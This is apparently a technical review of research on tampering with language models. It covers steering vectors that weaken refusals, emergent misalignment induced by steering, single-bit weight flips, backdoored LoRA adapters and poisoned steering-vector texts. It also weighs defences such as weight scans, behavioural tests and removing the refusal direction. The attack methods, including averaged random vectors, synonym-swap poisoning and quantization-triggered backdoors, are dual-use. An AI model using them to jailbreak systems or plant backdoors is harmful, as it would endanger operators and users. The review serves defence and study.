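An attacker may not need to find the refusal direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models and measured how often the models then complied with the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of harm. They had a Qwen3-8B model judge each answer as safe or unsafe and told it to count incoherent answers as safe, so the results don't count gibberish as compliance.

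The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0 percent to between 2 and 27 percent. The 2026 version, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, lowers this to between 1 and 13 percent. In both versions the top figure is for a single category of harm. Averaged over all ten categories, the 2026 rates were 4.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, so a random vector has roughly one chance in 25 of unlocking a given request. An attacker who can keep drawing new vectors needs only one that works, so the low success rate is much less of an obstacle than it would be with a single try.

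Vectors with a harmless meaning did about as much damage. Korznikov and colleagues took these vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as France or the Python programming language, which makes them popular for steering. Of the 1,000 features tested, 817 made Llama-3.1-8B comply with at least some harmful requests.

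One of the more effective features represented brand identity, and a company might well use it to adjust a chatbot's style. Korznikov and colleagues applied it using the default settings of a public steering service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. When they asked for a scam email, the model's response began with a refusal but then included the email.

The most effective feature unlocked only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that unlocked one request was not much more likely than others to unlock another. A provider that sells steering therefore can't reliably screen features by testing each one on a handful of prompts.

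Attackers also face the problem that a vector that unlocks one request often fails on others, but averaging several vectors largely solves it. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each unlocked the same request, then tested the averaged vector on the other 99 requests. Harmful compliance was about four times as high as with ordinary random vectors. It rose from 5.7 to 63.4 percent for Falcon3-7B, but on Qwen2.5-32B the averaged vector did worse than random ones.

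A simplified example shows why averaging might help. Suppose each successful vector consists of a small part s that all of them share, plus independent noise. Averaging 20 vectors leaves s unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Rescaling the average to the original length then gives a vector with a much larger shared part. The attacker doesn't need to know what s represents or have access to the weights. A malicious customer could carry out this attack through a service that applies customers' steering vectors and returns the model's answers.

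### How far a random push moves the model

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report far higher success rates for random changes than those in *The Rogue Scalpel*, at 89 percent for the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and 96 percent for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the difference comes from how they counted. They tried each of 100 harmful requests at every layer in turn, which meant 28 attempts per request for Qwen, and counted a request as a success if the attack worked at any layer. At the single most vulnerable layer, the rates were 45 percent for Qwen and 41 percent for Llama. These are still well above the figures in *The Rogue Scalpel*, but the two studies also used different requests, judges and ways of adding the vector.

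Choosing the direction of the change helps an attacker more than choosing the layer. Gu and colleagues also computed a direction from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would alter the probability of a given text. Using these directions raised the attack's success rate at the best layer to 74 percent for the Qwen model and 82 percent for the Llama model.

An attacker needs almost no knowledge to add random vectors to a model's activations, but the vectors used in two studies were large. Gu and colleagues describe their changes as small, which is misleading because they rescale each random vector to have the same mean and spread as the activation they add it to, making the two equally long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so adding one of equal length turns the activation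 by about 45 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of an activation, and a vector twice as long as the activation turns it by about 63 degrees.

Random steering probably works by disturbing many parts of the computation at once, rather than mainly by subtracting the refusal direction. By the same geometry, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically overlaps any fixed one by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so even a push twice as long as the activation moves it along the refusal direction by only about 3 percent of the activation's length. In some cases the model stops refusing but can still write. Pushing harder eventually destroys its ability to write too. In the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, compliance rose with strength and then fell as the answers lost coherence.

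### Steering vectors made for other purposes

Most people who steer a model build a vector for a trait they want more or less of, rather than using random vectors or the refusal direction. A common method, contrastive activation addition, runs the model twice on each of many multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two runs.

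Li and colleagues tested steering vectors on six models: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B, and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The vectors targeted traits including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and claims of self-awareness, none of which is about refusal. GPT-4o-mini classified the models' answers to the JailbreakBench requests as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model.

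These extremes occurred when the harmful request also came with a simple jailbreak prompt, which either forbade the model to apologise or made it open with a set sentence. Without such a prompt, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. In most cases, then, the vectors made weak prompt attacks strong but didn't jailbreak the model by themselves. Qwen 14B was an exception. A self-awareness vector alone raised its success rate from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt brought it to 80 percent.

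Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the angle between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Adding a vector with a negative cosine similarity also subtracts some of the refusal direction. In five of the six models, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in how much a vector changed the success of one of the jailbreak prompts. The smallest model, with 3 billion weights, showed no such relationship. The fits probably rest on few points, since the statistics for the smallest model imply about nine vectors.

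A vector's effect was hard to predict from its meaning. The vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights both made models safer, though the second also made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. If the overlap were the whole cause, this should have eliminated the changes in attack success, but in the five larger models it shrank them by only 15 to 25 percent on average. The cosine is therefore more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for explaining why. Refusal may depend on other directions that often occur with the measured one, or later layers may rebuild the removed component. In either case, a provider that removes one refusal direction from its steering vectors solves only a small part of the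 problem.

### Misalignment from a narrow task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could cause the same effect without changing the attacked model's weights.

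They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code. Then they ran the original and the fine-tuned copy on the same 6,000 programming requests, averaged the difference in activations at chosen layers, and added the average difference to the original model's activations. They tested the altered models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and counted only answers that GPT-4o-mini judged both harmful and coherent.

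Steering raised the share of harmful answers from between 0 and 4 percent to between 11 and 62 percent across six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Gemma3-12B was the most resistant and Qwen2.5-32B the least. The steered models gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned copies that the steering vectors came from, and their answers drifted into irrelevant code less often. This is probably because averaging over many prompts keeps the changes that fine-tuning made across all of them and drops some of those specific to code, though the experiments don't isolate this effect.

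The effect depended on what the copy had learned. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also produced harmful answers, but vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. So the damage depends on the direction in which the activations are pushed, not just on how hard. This also helps explain why these vectors worked across all 16 categories of harm in the two benchmarks, while the autoencoder features in *The Rogue Scalpel* generalised poorly.

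Cao and colleagues tested their steered model on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which consist of direct harmful requests, so "misalignment" is too strong a word for what they measured. Betley and colleagues had distinguished emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak because their fine-tuned models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Cao and colleagues' results show that a vector from a narrow task can broadly weaken refusals, which is serious, but they give little evidence about whether the steered model would volunteer harmful advice to a user who hadn't asked for it. An intruder who wanted to hurt a service's ordinary users would need the model to do that.

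The change also has to be the right strength. On Qwen3.5-27B, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful was 0.3 percent at the weakest setting, peaked at 37 percent at a moderate one, and fell to zero at the strongest. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at the strongest setting were coherent, so the drop to zero was not a return to safe behaviour.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar trade-off when they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 different behaviours. For traits such as deception and manipulation, steering scored 71 out of 100 on how strongly the answers showed the trait, slightly above the 69 from a plain instruction in the prompt. But across all behaviours, coherence averaged only 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 with prompting, and the answers often strayed from the question. The results of Cao and colleagues show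 that an attacker with a well-chosen vector and strength can do better than this average. An attacker who guesses the strength will more often produce a model that users quickly notice is broken.

### Why a single bit can matter

A steering vector changes thousands of numbers for each token, while an attacker who induces memory faults may be able to change only one bit of one weight. Whether that change matters depends mostly on how the computer stores the weight.

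The 16-bit format FP16 has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1,024)

The number 0.5 has E = 14, written 01110 in binary, and F = 0, which gives 2^−1. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use it to show how much the position of a flip matters:

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
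| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.500488 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

In the bottom row, 01110 becomes 11110, so E goes from 14 to 30 and the value from 2^−1 to 2^15. Turning this bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. The bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, and nearly all weights in a typical model lie in that range. A fault that turns the bit to 1 will therefore greatly increase the size of almost any weight it hits.

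One damaged weight can make a single entry of a vector so large that the other entries have almost no effect. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 entries of size about 1, and a damaged weight pushes one of them to 32,768. Most current transformers divide the vector by its root mean square before each attention and MLP step. The root mean square is now about 32,768/√4,096 = 512, so the other 4,095 entries shrink to about 0.002 and hardly any of the information they held reaches the next step.

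Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. In BF16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, and later calculations can overflow and crash the program. Models that store weights as 8-bit integers are more resistant to bit flips, because no flip can move a stored number outside the range −128 to 127.

### Flips in real hardware

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They spent about 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight cells in total that flipped.

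Four of these bit flips were tested on five image classifiers stored in FP16. Two of them changed the highest exponent bit. One of those two cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 percent to 0.02 percent, and cut the other classifiers' accuracy from between 57 and 77 percent to 0.12 percent or less. Random guessing would score 0.1 percent on the test's 1,000 classes, so the models had become useless. The remaining two flips changed fraction bits and moved accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

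These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each placing a different weight on the faulty cell. With one of the exponent flips, the average loss exceeded 99 percent of the original accuracy after only eight attempts.

For the attack to work, the attacker must run programs on the same card as the victim, share a memory bank with the victim's data, and influence where the victim's weights are stored. Error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair faults, must also be off. On the A6000, turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and would have repaired these single flips. Lin and colleagues produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. They could not say whether the A100 resists the attack in general or only the patterns they tried. The experiment shows that real faults can destroy a model's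 accuracy, but it did not test any language models.

### Flips in language models

Studies of language models mostly flip bits in software and assume that an attacker could flip the same ones in memory. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues looked for the most damaging single bit in seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They ruled out the crude exponent flip by requiring a changed weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights of its layer, so that a check for unusual values would miss it.

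Testing every bit would take far too long, so the researchers ranked weights by the gradient, which shows how strongly the model's error responds to a weight, multiplied by the largest change an allowed flip could make to that weight. For Qwen3-14B, they had to compute this score for only 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights. They then tried the top candidates one at a time.

With weights stored in BF16, flipping one bit brought every model to zero accuracy on MMLU. With weights stored as 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others needed up to seven. MMLU offers four choices, so a model that had only lost its knowledge would still get about 25 percent right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the models produced incoherent output with no usable answers, rather than fluent wrong ones. Anyone reading the output would notice the failure at once, though the altered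 weight would be hard to spot in the file.

More subtle damage takes more bit flips. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used fewer than 50 flips to make models give chosen false answers to chosen questions, with little effect on unrelated questions. In their example, a model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers other questions correctly. They selected the flips one at a time, weighing progress toward the false answer against damage to the model's performance on ordinary text and exam questions.

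Guo and colleagues also summarise earlier attacks. GenBFA made language models malfunction with three bit flips. PrisonBreak made models produce harmful content with fewer than 25, and SilentStriker made them give wrong answers in natural-sounding language. An attacker seems to need one flip to wreck a model but perhaps a few dozen to misuse it or turn it against its users.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that flipping a single bit can make a model produce harmful output. They searched Qwen and DeepSeek model files for sensitive bits, and report that flipping those in one group led to harmful content in 91 percent of samples. But the same flips cut average accuracy to about 5 percent, compared with 57 percent after random flips. A model that inaccurate may produce alarming sentences, but it's unlikely to help anyone competently with a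 crime. Yan and colleagues also report inducing a flip in real memory within 32 seconds, which cut a language model's accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. If others can repeat this, it would extend the hardware result from image classifiers to language models, but it would only show that a flip can destroy accuracy, not that it can make a model comply fluently with harmful requests.

The gap between what works in software and what is feasible on hardware is largest for subtle attacks. Each flip in *TFL* has to hit a particular bit of a particular weight. Lin and colleagues found an average of two weak cells per bank, and their card has between 192 and 384 banks. At 30 hours per bank, searching the whole card would take 8 to 16 months and, at the same rate, find perhaps 400 to 800 weak cells. Each has a fixed location and can usually flip in only one direction. Lining up dozens of them with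 the right bits of a model at the same time looks impractical on that card. A single flip is much more practical, because the attacker can try different placements until one damaging bit falls on one weak cell. Both would be easier on memory with more faults.

The number of changes needed doesn't matter to an attacker who can already write to the weight file, because they can make 50 flips, or 50 million changes, as easily as one. For them, the bit-flip studies are mainly evidence that an altered file can be almost identical to the original.

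### Do larger models hold up better?

There is only weak evidence that a small change matters less in larger models, which have more weights to spare. In the table of refusal ablation results, the attack's success rate without a system prompt fell from 80 percent for the smallest Llama-2 model to 63 percent for the largest, but in the Qwen family it rose slightly, from 75 to 79 percent. With the averaged random vector, Korznikov and colleagues unlocked 50 percent of requests on Llama-3.1-70B, about twice the rate for ordinary random vectors on that model.

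Some results show the opposite, with larger models more affected. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the same overlap with the refusal direction changed attack success about one and a half times as much in the 32-billion-weight Qwen model as in the 7-billion one. But under one of the two jailbreak prompts, steering moved the attack success rate by an average of 21 points in the 14-billion model and 13 in the 32-billion one. Cao and colleagues got more harmful answers from the Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion weights than from the one with 4 billion, but which of the larger two gave more depended on the benchmark.

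Yan and colleagues report that smaller models are more fragile to bit flips, but *SBFA* doesn't show a clear trend. In that paper, Guo and colleagues found 53 bits that could each ruin the smallest Qwen3 model's MMLU score, 15 in the next size up, and 38 and 40 in the two largest.

These results come from open models with at most 72 billion weights, and the bit-flip results for language models come from models with at most 14 billion. Open models with hundreds of billions of weights usually have a different design, called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights. A flipped bit in one expert would affect only the tokens that pass through that expert, which should limit the damage and make it harder to notice. Refusal ablation and steering act on the residual stream, which every token has, so this design seems less likely to protect against them.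 Outsiders can't run these experiments on proprietary models, and Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that their findings might not extend to such models.

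## Can a shared adapter or steering vector carry the attack?

An attacker who can't get into a company's servers can publish a file and wait for the company to install it. Small add-ons that change how an existing model behaves are well suited to this attack. People share them because they take little compute to make and are quick to download. Someone who wants a medical chatbot can train an adapter for an open model instead of retraining the model, and anyone who already has the model only needs to download the adapter.

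*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3,000 adapters for Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The makers of about 89 percent of the adapters surveyed had either withheld their training data or trained directly on public datasets. Users often have little besides an adapter's description and weights to judge it by.

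### What an adapter changes

A LoRA adapter leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 8. Together they hold 1/256 as many numbers as W. For an input x, the layer now computes

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

Ax is a list of eight numbers, and each one sets the strength of one of B's eight columns. An adapter therefore acts on each layer rather like eight steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input. A plain steering vector has the same strength for every input.

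Because an adapter's effect depends on the input, it can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. In the simplest case, one of the eight numbers stays near zero on ordinary text and becomes large when the trigger is present. Real backdoors usually spread over many layers.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a security filter. The filter labels each prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack an AI system. Lelle took 546 correctly labeled examples and added a few injections that began with a citation of an internet standard (an RFC) and were mislabeled "benign". An attacker who knew about the citation could then use it to get injections past the filter.

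| Poisoned examples added | Attack success, 1.5 billion weights | Attack success, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages over three training runs, and others come from a single run. Poisoning about 4 percent of the data was enough for the smaller model, and the larger one needed less. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 25 examples gave an average of 71 percent, but one of the three runs reached only about 30 percent.

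Normal accuracy didn't reveal the backdoor. The smaller model classified 95.7 percent of ordinary test prompts correctly both without poisoned data and with 25 poisoned examples.

An attacker can add a backdoor to a popular adapter instead of building a useful one. Chen and colleagues do this without seeing the adapter's training data. A language model writes inputs suited to the adapter's task, and the adapter answers them, which produces a substitute training set. They train a heavily poisoned adapter on this set, then merge it with the original, keeping the original's values in the parts that matter most for normal work. On four adapters, the backdoor was triggered by accident 50 to 70 percent less often than with earlier methods, which gives users fewer chances to notice something odd.

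### What behavioural tests catch

Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors without using knowledge of the trigger. The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the filter classifies the result as benign. The adapter is suspect if the rate for one phrase is far above the average, or if the average itself is high.

The test perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones as long as the list included an RFC citation, even one the attacker hadn't used. The adapters had learned to react to "RFC" and a number rather than to the exact phrase. With no RFC citations in the list, the test still caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The ones it missed had backdoors that worked only part of the time. The threshold from the small Qwen model also correctly classified every adapter tried for the larger Qwen model and for Llama.

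The method's weakness is that the tester has to guess the right vocabulary. Citations of other technical standards, with the same structure as the RFC ones, triggered a strongly poisoned Qwen adapter only 17 percent of the time. The Llama adapters had instead learned to respond to the word "per" at the start of the citation. When Lelle used a trigger made mostly of ordinary English words, the statistic for detecting one unusually effective phrase failed entirely on a list without that trigger.

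A filter with two labels is also an easy case for a tester, because only one kind of error helps the attacker. A backdoored chatbot might recommend a particular drug or reveal private data, so its tester would have to guess both the attacker's goal and the trigger.

Some backdoors stay dormant until something other than the prompt activates them. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) presents an adapter that behaves well on the full-precision model but redirects chosen decisions once the operator quantizes the base model. The attack worked with five quantization methods, and the attacker didn't need to know which one the operator would use. An operator can address this by testing the adapter on the quantized model that will serve users, since a test at full precision would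 miss the backdoor.

### What weight scans catch

A defender can scan an adapter's weights for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), a classifier sorted 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters without error for each of three model families. The classifier uses 20 numbers per adapter, which describe the size and shape of BA in the attention matrices of one layer.

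Lelle's results are less encouraging. On the small Qwen model, one statistic, the variation in the size of BA across the model's matrices, also separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter model it did little better than chance: a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about 65 percent of the time. Poisoning shifted the score by about four times the natural spread among clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the larger one, where the random starting values of training affected the score more than poisoning did.

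The two studies also differ on what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned updates concentrate in a few directions, whereas Lelle found measures of concentration close to useless. The adapters they used may explain the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained only the attention matrices of a single layer, so the backdoor had to fit there. Lelle's adapters changed attention and MLP matrices in every layer, and the backdoor worked mainly through the MLPs.

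Attackers can choose which layers to train, and the paper introducing the classifier found clean and poisoned adapters much harder to tell apart in early layers than in late ones. The paper also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to evade the scan. The classifier needs a few hundred labelled adapters for each new model family.

False alarms are another problem. Lelle set the thresholds so that none of four clean adapters triggered them. Even if those four had been an independent test, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. A test of fifty clean adapters with no false alarms would still be consistent with a rate of about 6 percent, or 6,000 wrongly flagged files for every 100,000 honest ones. Public adapters are also messier than those in a laboratory. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined 80 at random and found that only 6 were fit for use with the base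 model they were listed under in the search. Some of the others were made for another version of the model, and some had weights so close to zero that they do almost nothing. These are mistakes rather than attacks, but a scanner that looks for anything unusual would flag many of them.

Attacks don't always carry over to new settings either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran published attacks and defences under the same conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another, and attacks that edit weights had less effect on modern open models than on older ones.

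### How harmless texts produce a harmful vector

Steering vectors are even smaller, and people already share them. The inference engine llama.cpp has a built-in option for loading a downloaded vector, and Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several popular models. Some people also share the texts used to compute a vector so that others can recompute it.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to poison those texts. Its datasets consist of 20 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are identical except that one includes an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase. Averaging the difference in activations across the pairs gives a vector that makes the model write in lowercase.

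The attacker leaves the instruction alone and swaps a few other words for near-synonyms, such as "short" for "concise" or "letter" for "message". Each swap slightly changes the activation, and the attacker searches for swaps that turn the vector toward less refusal. If the swaps move every prompt in the first group by a small amount d in that direction and every prompt in the second group by d the other way, the two averages move apart by 2d, however many prompts there are. Ordinary differences in wording would mostly cancel out because they point in many directions.

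The attack succeeded with about 120 word swaps, or 6 percent of the words the attacker was free to change. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the anti-refusal direction, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10, while the poisoned vectors had similarities between 0.22 and 0.59. Each search took about ten minutes on one GPU.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested Spanish, French, lowercase and bold-text vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55 percent of harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11 percent in seven of the eight cases. The poisoned vectors kept their advertised effect, and two of them produced it more reliably than the clean versions. One of the two lowercase vectors would have hidden the attack poorly, because even its clean version rarely produced lowercase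 text.

### Why a certificate doesn't help

In this scenario, the attacker's download includes the steering vector, the texts it was computed from, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector matches the texts. A suspicious user can recompute the vector from the texts and get the same result.

The certificate correctly proves that nobody altered the vector after computing it from these texts. It doesn't show that the vector is safe, because the harm comes from the texts and a correct calculation reproduces it. A signature on the file would have the same limit, since it would only identify the publisher and show that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

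Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for harmful or manipulated entries. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control group and none of the harmless ones, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those 17 were variants of one sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the search had replaced "refrigerator" with words that sound alarming alongside a mention of a child. Individually, the other texts contain little that looks harmful, because the harm comes from the average of their activations.

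### Taking the refusal direction out of the vector

A defender who can run the model can measure its refusal direction r, scale it to length 1, and remove it from the untrusted vector v:

v′ = v − r(r·v)

This is the same subtraction as in refusal ablation, but the defender applies it to the vector rather than to the model's activations. Since r·v′ = 0, adding αv′ to an activation h leaves its component along r unchanged:

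r·(h + αv′) = r·h

At that layer, the steering no longer weakens the refusal signal along r, whatever strength the attacker recommends. In the experiments, this removed an average of 82 percent of the gap in attack success between poisoned and clean vectors. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 percentage points, and clean vectors were nearly unaffected.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues then let the attacker adapt to a related defence, which rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction exceeds a limit. They repeated the search on the Llama lowercase vector, where the attack had worked best, and discarded every candidate above the limit. With a limit of 0.10, attack success fell from 55 to 5.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the clean vector. With a looser limit of 0.30, it was 8.3 percent.

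That is a good result for the defender, but the attacker adapted very little. The attacker still tried to turn the vector toward r, the one direction the defender was watching, only less far. At the loosest limit, the search stopped at a similarity of 0.21, so the search itself partly limited the attack. The experiment doesn't cover a more determined attacker, who would ignore r and search directly for a vector that makes the model comply after the defender's subtraction.

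### Cleaning ordinary vectors

Vectors that nobody has poisoned can also weaken refusals as a side effect, which is evidence that such an attack could work. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to repair vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness by subtracting the standard refusal direction, but this helped much less than it had with the poisoned vectors.

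Their method, CAST, learns which direction to subtract. It searches for the one whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, under two constraints: the vector must keep nearly all of its intended effect, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests than before. If the search breaks a constraint, the penalty for breaking it grows until the search complies. These are the average attack success rates over the three behaviours and seven attack scenarios:

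| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 13 to 45 percent of the damage. CAST undid more than 90 percent on Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that were not used in the search. On average, the vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of their intended effect. On borderline harmless prompts, the highest false refusal rate was 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's.

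Recovery was higher for poisoned vectors, at 82 percent, because the poisoner had aimed at the refusal direction. Subtracting that direction removed most of the payload. Ordinary vectors do much of their damage through other directions, which a poisoner could use too. That makes CAST the more promising defence, but Li and Kasneci tested it on their own vectors, not on any designed to defeat it. It also requires a new search for each vector, with suitable sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

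### Is the defender ahead?

The defender probably has the advantage against plain steering vectors that weaken refusals. The attacker must fix a few thousand numbers before the defender acts, and can't hide their effect behind a trigger. Running harmful requests with and without the vector is therefore a strong test. The lowest rate among the poisoned vectors was 20 percent, meaning the vector made the model comply with that share of harmful requests. At that rate, the chance that 20 independent requests all fail to reveal the vector is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. An adapter with an unknown trigger could pass the same test on thousands of requests.

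This advantage depends on the payload being what the defender expects. The malicious steering component in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* inserts advertising rather than weakening refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of neutral shopping questions that led to a mention of Coca-Cola from 27 to 98 percent. Refusals of harmful requests also rose, from 84 to 98 percent, so a test for weakened refusals would show an improvement. Subtracting the refusal direction would leave most of the advertising in place and might cancel the extra refusals that users installed the component to get.

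The gate also makes the component's effect depend on the input, as an adapter's effect does. The defender has to make sure that a downloaded "vector" is in fact a list of numbers. Four of the eight steering libraries the paper audits use file formats that can run code when loaded, and none of the eight limits which layers an add-on may change.

An operator who suspects an add-on can remove it, as long as nobody has merged it into the base model's weights. Detecting a malicious add-on is harder. For adapters, no method tested so far does so reliably unless the defender guesses the trigger by luck or has a scan calibrated to the right model. With steering vectors, operators can often avoid this problem by computing their own. A company that wants lowercase answers, for example, can write the prompts itself instead of trusting a stranger's, because twenty pairs are enough to compute the vector.

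## Is behaviour harder to restore than to break?

When an operator removes a malicious adapter from an otherwise untouched model, the old behaviour returns at once. Other kinds of tampering leave no component that can be removed so easily. It seems natural to assume that breaking a model's behaviour is easier than restoring it, and this assumption rests on several separate ideas. A question usually has far more wrong answers than right ones. Some edits, such as ablation, discard information. Large edits give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. A repair also has to preserve everything that still works, while an attacker who wants to ruin a service has no need to limit the damage.

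### Removing an answer and choosing a new one

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran 44,596 edits on Google's Gemma-2-2B to test whether the edits could replace one factual answer with another. Answering each question took two steps, such as identifying the state that contains Dallas and then naming its capital. Birardi and Paulo split the computation of the model's MLPs into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations, and grouped the features that responded to the same concept.

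To change an answer, the researchers suppressed the features for the original question and amplified those for a different one. For example, they tried to change the answer from Indianapolis, the capital of Indiana, to Saint Paul, the capital of Minnesota. As a control, they repeated the edits with random features from outside the concept groups, using the same number in each layer.

| Subject | Old answer gone, targeted edit | Old answer gone, random edit | Chosen answer given, targeted edit | Chosen answer given, random edit |
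|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% → 72.8% | 4.6% → 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% → 77.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% → 41.7% | 0.5% → 7.6% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% → 18.9% | 0.0% → 1.1% |

The figures before the arrows come from one fixed setting, and those after them come from a search for the best setting for each pair of answers. Random edits removed the old answer about as well as targeted ones, and more often in three of the four subjects. But they rarely produced the chosen replacement. Their best result was 7.6 percent, for company founders, compared with 41.7 percent for targeted edits. The random figures for state capitals are inconsistent, since a search that keeps the best attempt shouldn't lower the success rate. Both figures are tiny, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is right.

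Birardi and Paulo also tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the 49 other states. A person had labelled 22 features that matter for this answer. Amplifying about four of them at a time worked for 38 states, while amplifying the 100 features with the most influence on the output worked for only 6. With the labels shuffled, the same 22 features never worked. Making the model give a chosen answer therefore depends much more on knowing which features represent it than on making a big change.

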